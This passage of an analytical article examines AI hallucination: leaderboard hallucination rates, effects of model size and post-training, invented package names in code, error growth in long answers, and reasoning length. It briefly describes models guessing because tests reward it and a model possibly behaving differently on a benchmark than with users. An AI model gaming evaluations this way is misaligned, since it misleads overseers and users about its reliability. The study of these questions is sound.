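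To compare models by size, Jackson and colleagues used only open-weight models, because their parameter counts are public. Accuracy clearly increased with parameter count, as expected from the evidence on recall. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and parameter count was a poor predictor of index scores. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, scored better on the index than some larger models. Llama 3.1 405B, with a hallucination rate of 51%, beat versions of Kimi K2 more than twice its size.

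Performance on other tasks didn't reliably predict a model's score on the index either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's general measure of ability but poorly on the index, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B did comparatively well on the index, although it ranked below newer models on many tests of general ability.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about 1 billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. It still had the lowest rate in the August standings. A model that small would presumably get most of the test questions wrong if it answered them, so it must have declined to answer nearly all of them.

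A developer can therefore train even a very small model to decline. But declining everything takes no self-knowledge, and a 1% rate doesn't show that MiniCPM5-1B can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. So far, no model has led on both accuracy and the hallucination rate:

| Standings | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
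| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The April figures come from a later version of the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues started at launch. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard at the start of that month. The last row uses a different set of questions from the others.

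### The latest standings

Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the original test. The grading model has also changed.

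The leading models differ widely on the new questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). All four are among their developers' strongest models, so a lack of general ability can't explain why two of them guess on half or more of the questions they don't get right.

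The published scores also reveal how often some of these models are wrong overall. The index, which version 1.1 calls the net score, is accuracy minus error share. Writing $A$ for accuracy, $H$ for the hallucination rate and $I$ for the index, all as fractions,

$$I = A - (1-A)H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{I+H}{1+H} \quad \text{and} \quad H = \frac{A-I}{1-A}.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and a rate of 11%, which gives an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. The same formulas fill in the other gaps:

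| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |

Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right of the models in the standings, but it gives wrong answers to more than a fifth of them. Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which favours Carbon. In medicine or law, a wrong answer often does more harm than a right answer does good, which would favour Carbon even more strongly.

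### How far one developer's models can move

A year earlier, Google's best model was among the most likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 88% and the highest accuracy of any model tested. It still led the index, with a score of 13, because of that accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader.

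The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate of about 50%, 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy hardly changed: on Jackson and colleagues' test in March 2026, before the questions changed, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 39 to about 22, while right answers fell by one. Nearly all the extra abstentions therefore seem to have replaced wrong answers. If the update had simply made the model abstain more often on all questions, it would also have declined many it could answer.

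Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% and Argon's 4% were measured on the new question set, so not all of the fall from 88% can be read as improvement. But removing easy questions probably affected accuracy more than the hallucination rate, because strong models had already answered most of them correctly and the rate excludes correct answers. The new questions and new grader could have changed the rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for most of a 77-point fall, especially since 38 of those points came before the test changed.

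Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported a large drop in hallucination rate for OpenAI's models too, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from version 1.1, so it does not prove that OpenAI's models got worse again.

### A higher hallucination rate can go with fewer errors

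Two models from mid-2026 resemble the invented pair in the first section, where the model with the higher hallucination rate made fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.8 had an accuracy of 46.6% and a hallucination rate of 35.9%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the same test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had an accuracy of 25% and a hallucination rate of 28%. Willison (2026) says GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*. Anthropic does not disclose the size of Opus 4.8.

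| Out of 100 questions | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 25 |
| Wrong | 19 | 21 |
| Declined or partly right | 34 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 36% | 28% |

Opus 4.8 makes slightly fewer errors than GLM-5.2 because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. The difference is larger when we count only definite answers and leave out partly right ones. About 29% of Opus 4.8's answers are then wrong, compared with 46% of GLM-5.2's.

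Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious models for software that can look things up, because an abstention can trigger a search. But GLM-5.2's lower hallucination rate would give it no advantage over Opus 4.8 here, even if every search succeeded. If partly right answers are treated as abstentions, Opus 4.8 would leave the user with 19 wrong answers and GLM-5.2 with 21, since each would search only when it abstained. GLM-5.2 would also need many more searches. A model with GLM-5.2's knowledge and an even lower hallucination rate would do better than Opus 4.8.

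The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size in general. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, had higher hallucination rates than both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2, and V4 Flash has fewer than half as many.

### Requests that no one can fulfil

A user can also ask for something that does not exist, and the right response is then to say so. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models do this by giving 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also wrote 91 similar but possible requests, to catch models that refuse everything.

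Some of the requests were impossible in principle. One asked for code that counts exactly how many different items appear in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Others named something that could exist but doesn't, such as "express-fastrouter", supposedly a JavaScript package. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, in this case npm. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and fill the package with malicious code, and anyone who follows the model's instructions will install it.

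Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note that explained why each request could not be met, and its labels matched human labels 94% of the time. A response counted as a hallucination if it supplied code that relied on the invented thing or claimed to do the impossible, even if the model had first expressed doubt. This is stricter than the rule for facts in AA-Omniscience.

Across all the models, 54% of responses to the 270 requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were sound answers of another kind, such as silently correcting a misspelt name. Excessive caution was not a problem, because the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be met. The share of hallucinations fell with size, but by very different amounts:

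| Parameters | Impossible in principle | Plausible but non-existent | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The last column is part of the one before it. Rust is another programming language with its own registry. The correlation between model size and hallucination was −0.71 for impossible requests and −0.47 for plausible inventions. With only 17 models, the second correlation could be due to chance ($p = 0.059$).

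The difference is likely because textbooks and papers explain famous impossibility results many times. A larger model has learned more of these results, as it has other facts. But no text explains that "express-fastrouter" was never published. To detect that a package is missing, a model must have learned the real packages well enough to flag an unfamiliar name, and npm has a huge number of obscure ones. The models detected 86% of misspelt package names, which they could compare with the real names, but made up code for 94% of the non-existent npm packages.

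Dasu and colleagues say that scale has almost no effect on whether models invent plausible things. That fits the figures for npm and Rust, but it is too strong for a fall from 0.88 to 0.61, which is almost a third. The groups also differed in age and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The researchers ran every model up to 32 billion parameters with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy, and ran the five largest at full precision.

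### Two pairs of related models

To isolate the effect of size, Dasu and colleagues point to gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, two OpenAI models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model did a little better on impossible requests (0.26 against 0.30) and no better on plausible inventions (0.80 against 0.79).

This is good evidence that more parameters do not automatically make a model admit ignorance more often, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. Both models use a mixture of experts. The larger has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). The difference in precision also applies to these two models.

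Another pair of models in the same data suggests the opposite. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both date from 2024 and use all their parameters for every token, and the researchers ran both with 4-bit weights. The smaller hallucinated on 69% of the requests and refused 18%, while the larger hallucinated on 37% and refused 48%. This is in some ways a cleaner comparison than the gpt-oss pair, and size seems to have helped a great deal. Together, the results suggest that what a developer does with the extra parameters matters, or that most of the benefit comes before a model reaches a certain size, but two pairs are too few to tell.

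Models of equal size can differ just as much. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of the requests, almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, although both descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53%.

In 19% of all hallucinations, the response included a warning that the thing in question might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but supplied the code anyway. Among the three models that hallucinated least, the figure was 29%. These proportions are rough, because the judge and the human labels agreed on this kind of detail only 67% of the time. More knowledge would not have helped much in these cases, because the model had already produced the right warning. Further training might have taught it to stop there.

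The wording of the request mattered too. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for "our internal docs" and on 43% of those from someone learning the language. No request was tested in both wordings, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for the type of request. This 21-point gap is larger than the one between the middle and largest model-size groups on impossible requests.

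### How much depends on post-training?

On factual questions, post-training appears to have a larger effect than model size. The best evidence is that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy stayed almost constant. A substantial change in size should have changed accuracy too. However, Google has not published enough to rule out other changes, and greater knowledge could have raised accuracy by about as much as greater caution lowered it. Still, no comparison of released models shows size alone reducing the hallucination rate on factual questions by close to 38 points.

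Differences within a single product line also fit this view. When AA-Omniscience launched, Anthropic's small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a hallucination rate of 26%, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were at 48%. In Robertson and colleagues' test of short descriptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined far fewer questions than the 8-billion or 405-billion model. If size controlled abstention, it should have been in the middle.

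Size probably matters less directly. A larger model may have a better internal signal of what it knows, which would make it easier to train to decline questions it can't answer. The Qwen2.5-Coder results would fit this explanation, as would those from HalluHard, a test of long conversations in which larger versions of GPT-5 and Claude made fewer errors. Neither set of results isolates the effect, because a larger model also knows more and needs to guess less often.

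Published hallucination rates don't isolate it either, because each model's rate covers only the questions that model missed. Claude Fable 5.1's rate covers only 32% of the test's questions, while GLM-5.2's covered 75% of those in the earlier version.

Comparisons between developers have further problems. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' sizes secret. Artificial Analysis has guessed from Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy that it might be much larger than its rivals, but that guess can't be used as evidence that larger models are more accurate, because it already assumes they are. The models also run at different effort settings, which change how much they compute before answering. Some entries may combine more than one model. Artificial Analysis' August standings list Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions.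 GPT-5 wrote the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's models better.

Developers also have different aims, and they respond to how tests are scored. Many tests give no credit for declining to answer, so a model scores better by guessing. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its headline ranking on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination, which gives developers a reason to improve both. A model trained with this ranking in mind might decline readily when the prompt invites it to, as this test's prompt does, but still guess when a user just asks a question.

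## Do longer answers and longer reasoning add errors?

A longer answer usually has more errors because it contains more claims, and the later claims also tend to be less accurate than the earlier ones. Larger models also become less accurate as an answer goes on, but they start with far fewer errors and generally remain more accurate to the end. By contrast, a few hundred tokens of reasoning before an answer often help a model recall facts, while further reasoning mostly changes how often the model guesses.

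### The compounding argument

The best-known argument that long answers must fail comes from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who, according to Brown University (2026), still regards language models as essentially a dead end. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from all the tokens before it, including their own. In slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun gives each token a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

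$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, a model would get 37% of its 1,000-token answers right, and less than 1% of its 5,000-token answers. Reducing $e$ delays this decline but doesn't stop it. A better model with $e = 0.0001$ would get 90% of its 1,000-token answers right, but only 61% of its 5,000-token answers.

The formula gives the chance that an answer contains no errors, which is a strict standard. Suppose each claim in a biography has a 95% chance of being right, wherever it appears. A biography with 40 claims then has only a 13% chance of being free of errors, yet on average 38 of its claims are right. The formula does not imply that the error rate rises as the answer goes on.

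*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Fridman asked whether accurate training text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that training can cover the questions most people ask, but not the enormous number of unusual ones. His reply gives a good reason to expect a higher $e$ on unusual questions, but it doesn't show that errors compound.

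The third assumption matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance per token of making an error and, after an error, a 0.01 chance per token of recovering. The probability that it is on track then levels off at about 91% (0.01 / 0.011) instead of falling towards zero. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits real success rates better than LeCun's, especially where software checks each step. A proof checker, for example, can reject a bad step and let the model try again. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so its analysis of long outputs can't show whether models recover.

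Recovery is less useful in a plain factual answer. A model that gives a wrong birth date and then writes three accurate sentences has recovered, but the answer still contains the wrong date, and the reader may believe it.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the first two assumptions. They argue that most tokens are easy, because grammar and the preceding words nearly determine them, and that the risk lies in a few "key" tokens such as names, facts and logical turning points. If there are $k$ key tokens, then

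$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Dividing the tokens in this way changes little by itself. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1.1% chance of error, and all the other tokens are correct, the chance of an error-free answer is still 37%. The decline slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer, as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. Their main evidence is the finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. But if that share is stable, a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, and the decline is still exponential.

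The hypothesis may hold for a long argument that depends on a few early decisions. It seems much less likely to hold for a biography, where almost every sentence adds a name or a date.

Their point about independence is stronger. Suppose 1,000-token answers average one error each. If the errors are independent, about 37% of answers have none. If errors come in clusters of ten, about 90% of answers have none and the rest have about ten each. Clustering makes error-free answers more common than LeCun's formula predicts, but it also means that one error makes others nearby more likely.

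### How one error could lead to another

Errors might cluster because of exposure bias. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text, but when it answers a question, it predicts from its own text, which may already contain a mistake unlike anything in training. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses results from robotics-style imitation learning to bound the total error. If errors don't accumulate, the total grows in proportion to length. In the worst case, it grows with the square of length, so a text ten times as long would have a hundred times the total error.

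The direct evidence from older models is hard to interpret. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that GPT-2's errors in estimating a sentence's probability grew faster with length than expected from its average error per token. But longer sentences are also rarer, and a poor probability estimate is not the same as a false statement.

For factual errors, the usual term is "snowballing", which Zhang, Press and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. A model gives a wrong answer early on, then supports it with further false claims, including some it could identify as false if asked about them separately. For example, a model that has wrongly called someone a chemist might then make up a chemistry degree for them. HalluHard tests for a similar effect across the turns of a conversation.

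### Do larger models deteriorate faster?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. The study tested 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and reasoning mode off. The prompts came from three benchmarks: 64 biographies from FActScore, 401 open-topic requests from LongFact++, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, which draws on real chatbot conversations.

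Claude split each answer into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. It searched the web for the first two benchmarks and used a fixed set of web pages for the third. No human checked a sample of its labels.

Chakrabarti then fitted a curve relating a claim's position in the answer to its chance of being unsupported, and calculated how much that chance rose from start to finish as a percentage of its starting value. For Qwen3-32B on the biographies, 13.8% of claims are wrong at the start and the relative rise is 229.6%, so the rate at the end is 13.8% × 3.296, or about 45%. The other Qwen3 models work out as follows:

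| Parameters | Wrong at start | Wrong at end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 2% | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.2 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 92.2% | 25.7 | 39% | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 69.2% | 26.8 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 35.9% | 20.1 | 127% | 3.0 |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 45.5% | 31.7 | 230% | 5.2 |

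The paper's headline figure, that deterioration grows up to 39-fold with scale, compares the relative rises in error rate of the 1.7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. This comparison is misleading because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 90% can have a relative rise of at most about 11%, and the smallest model has even less room to get worse.

The last column avoids this problem because odds (the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right) have no upper limit. By this measure, the two smallest models deteriorate least and the 4-billion-parameter model deteriorates most, but there is no steady trend among the models larger than the smallest two. On LongFact++, the error rate rises by 17 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 for the 4-billion model. In the OLMo family, the larger model deteriorates less than the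 smaller one on biographies but more on LongFact++.

Bigger models are mostly more reliable in the ordinary sense in these data, although Chakrabarti opens the paper by calling them less reliable. Qwen3-32B is wrong less often at the end of a biography than Qwen3-0.6B is at the start. The 32-billion model has a higher error rate at the end than the 14-billion one, but the margins of error overlap. Llama 3.1 8B does better than both, with an error rate that rises from about 10% to 29%, so model family again matters more than size.

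Errors do become more frequent as an answer goes on, however. The error rate in Qwen3-32B's biographies roughly triples by the end, so a reader who checks the first few claims and finds them right would probably trust the rest too much.

It is less clear that earlier errors cause this rise. A biography normally begins with the best-known facts about a person, such as their nationality and occupation, and continues with awards, dates and minor works. The later details appear in fewer texts, so a model would get more of them wrong even if earlier errors had no effect. The statistical fit adjusts for some subjects being harder than others, but not for the order of facts within an answer.

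Chakrabarti also compared error rates after false and true claims in LongFact++ answers that contained both. Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 80% of the time after a false claim and 74% after a true one, while Qwen3-8B was wrong 50% and 29% of the time. The ratio of the two rates rises from 1.08 for the smaller model to 1.71 for the larger, but here too the smaller model had little room to get worse. The odds ratio grows from 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.3 at 1.7 billion, then hardly changes up to 8 billion. Some of this clustering would occur without snowballing, because obscure facts tend to appear together, for example in a list of someone's minor awards.

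### Average disagreement and its spread

To explain the deterioration, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, usually the largest in its family. For each token $x$ that the model might choose next, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability for the token and $p_O$ is the stronger model's. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

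$$\text{mean of } \delta^2 = (\text{mean of } \delta)^2 + \text{variance of } \delta.$$

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. The second is the variance of the disagreements, which Chakrabarti calls risk. Suppose a model gives two possible years a probability of 50% each, while the stronger model gives them 90% and 10%. The disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61. Their mean is 0.51, which squared is 0.26, and their variance is 1.21, so risk makes up 82% of the total. If the model draws the second year, everything it writes next follows from a date to which the stronger model gives only a 10% probability.

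Risk's share of the squared disagreement grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Both parts shrank, but the average part shrank faster, so the larger share doesn't mean the larger models were riskier. Some of this is arithmetic, because the squared average always shrinks faster than the spread as two models come closer together. If the stronger model in the example gave the two years 60% and 40%, the variance would fall from 1.21 to 0.04, yet risk would make up 99% of the total. Disagreement is also not the same as error, because the stronger model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, itself gets many claims wrong by the end of a biography.

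The split is more useful for explaining why some errors are hard to detect. A model's own uncertainty jumps at the start of the first false claim, then falls by half within a single token. The spread takes three to five tokens to fall by half, but it can't be calculated from the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy, a detector that measures disagreement between repeated answers, gave scores about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common. Such a detector may therefore catch the first error but miss several that follow.

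Chakrabarti also tested whether reducing the spread prevents false claims. The stronger model ran alongside the weaker one. Whenever the stronger model gave a high probability to a token that the weaker one underrated, the software adjusted the next token or two. It lowered the probability of tokens whose disagreement was far from the average, while keeping the average fixed. In the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 35% to 13%, and for OLMo-3-7B from 61% to 39%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the improvement didn't come just from saying less.

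This is the paper's best evidence that a few badly sampled tokens can make the rest of an answer worse. On four of the six models, increasing the spread brought little or no benefit, so disturbing the model at those points isn't enough to explain the result. But the method needs a stronger model at every step, and a user who had one could ask it the question directly. Chakrabarti calls the figures an upper bound, partly because they use the best setting for each model, chosen after seeing the results. Four of the models contributed only 20 to 23 answers each. The method also uses the stronger model's probabilities to choose where to act and which tokens to suppress, so some of that model's knowledge may have influenced the answers.

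A second experiment intervened only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence because it included only cases in which the second claim had been false, so resampling the text alone would have produced some true claims. After the intervention, Qwen3-8B was still wrong in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with its usual 50% after a false claim, although these cases may have been harder.

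### More reasoning mostly changes how often a model guesses

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which gives it a chance to catch mistakes but also more text in which to make them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, on three closed-book question sets. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure.

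Some reasoning was often much better than none. These are results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as percentages of all questions:

| | Right, little or no reasoning | Wrong, little or no reasoning | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 25% | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 82% | 22% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 48% |
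| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 77% | 3% | 30% |

The models used only about 190 to 620 tokens of reasoning on average. GPT-5 doubled its accuracy, so it must have held many facts that it failed to produce straight away. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing extra but declined to answer far more often. The gains were larger on FRAMES, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65%. FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

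Reasoning for longer improved accuracy much less. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was the main exception, because its smallest token limits cut the reasoning off before it had finished.

Errors often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for Grok-3 mini and for a distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs).

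Nearly all of these changes came from models answering more or fewer questions, not from recalling facts better or worse. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at the lower setting. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions and 7% became correct answers. Longer reasoning has no fixed effect on hallucination, since it led some models to answer more questions and others to decline more.

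Zhao and colleagues also found what looks like snowballing within the reasoning. When asked when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first generated "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended with fairly confident wording about the year, which was wrong. They report that at higher reasoning effort, wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning instead of 46%, and they interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias. But the reasoning was also more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens than before, which makes this figure weak support for their explanation.

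Because reasoning adds no facts to the parameters, there is a limit on what it can do without a search tool. If $A$ is the true answer, $\hat p$ the trained model, $\hat R$ its final response and $c$ the question, then

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the reasoning, the response can't carry more information about the true answer than the model does. But a model can still work out a fact from others it knows, which is why reasoning helps with the Pink Floyd question.

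Extra computation can still reduce errors if the model uses it for separate attempts. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy hardly improved for most of them, but all five gave fewer wrong answers, with a drop of 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, mainly because they declined to answer more often. In mathematics, the same method also produces more right answers. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Voting can remove arithmetic mistakes because they differ between attempts, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

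The effect of longer reasoning can depend on whether the model has a search tool. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

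The belief that reasoning makes models hallucinate more comes largely from one table. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which reports the results of their safety tests. One test was PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other two can be calculated from them if OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the error share, as it is elsewhere.

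| PersonQA | Accuracy | Error share | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

o3 made twice as many errors as o1, the older model, although it also knew more. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to its smaller size and weaker knowledge of the world.

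The table can't show that reasoning causes hallucinations, because o1 is a reasoning model too. The biggest change between o1 and o3 was in how often the model declined to answer. The gap in error rates was much smaller on SimpleQA, where 51% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with 44% of o1's. Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved so many headlines and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

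The later system card for GPT-5, whose thinking version replaced o3, reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings, so the newer model seems to depend less on long reasoning to get facts right.

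The flagged conversations came from users of earlier models, so the test concentrates on those models' mistakes and may understate the errors of a new model that makes different ones. But Artificial Analysis also found that the hallucination rate fell sharply between the same two models, on questions that didn't come from OpenAI's users. The card's hallucination section doesn't include PersonQA, so it gives no direct comparison with o3.

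## What is the argument that models summarise text instead of storing facts?

Developers have reduced hallucinations a good deal, but nothing described so far has eliminated them. One explanation is that a language model composes its answers from a learned summary of its training text, instead of storing facts as a reference book does. The summary consists of patterns and approximate facts without their sources. The best-known versions of this argument come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer. They are right that models lose details and sources, but it doesn't follow that models have no internal picture of the world or that making them larger can't help.

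### The argument in five steps

The argument is about closed-book recall, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true.
2. The parameters therefore keep associations, not records of facts with their sources.
3. To answer a question, the model rebuilds a statement from those associations.
4. Where the associations are blurred, the likeliest wording can be false.
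5. Nothing in this process checks the wording against evidence.

"Fuzzy grounding" is a short name for the result. Grounding is the link between a statement and the evidence that would show it to be true. When a clerk reads a birth date from a register, anyone can check the page. A model's answer comes from parameters adjusted by training on a great many texts, and nobody can trace the answer back to any one of them. This applies to true and false answers alike. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, stresses that both come from the same statistical process, and expects that process to produce some errors even with perfect training data.

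Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone, because a model with room for every sentence could predict its training text best by storing it word for word. Chiang says models don't do this because they lack the space, while Marcus attributes it to the way neural networks are built. Adding parameters would give a model more space but wouldn't change its design, so scaling should help more if Chiang is right than if Marcus is.

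### Marcus and the missing records

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus defines a world model as a stable internal representation of particular things that a system can keep up to date. An ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. A video game has one too, which records each character's location and the player's inventory. Marcus argues that language models have nothing comparable. Nobody can point to where a model stores everything about a certain person, or to a procedure for updating that entry.

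In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), Marcus says he thinks a model does something like filling in blanks instead of storing facts. In his template, a named person has a nationality, a profession and something they are known for, and the model fills the blanks with words that often occur together. His example is an AI-written biography that called the actor Harry Shearer British, although Shearer was born and raised in Los Angeles. Many entertainers are British, so "British" often appears near the words that describe Shearer's work. The biography also gave the name of Shearer's character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls.

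Something like this template does appear in the smallest models. One that Smith, Shock and colleagues tested cited the same political science book eight times with different years. The Shearer biography is weaker evidence, because Marcus attributes it to Google's AI Overviews, which writes summaries for search results. If the system had web pages in its input, it failed to use them, so blurred memory can't be the whole explanation.

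### Henrietta the chicken

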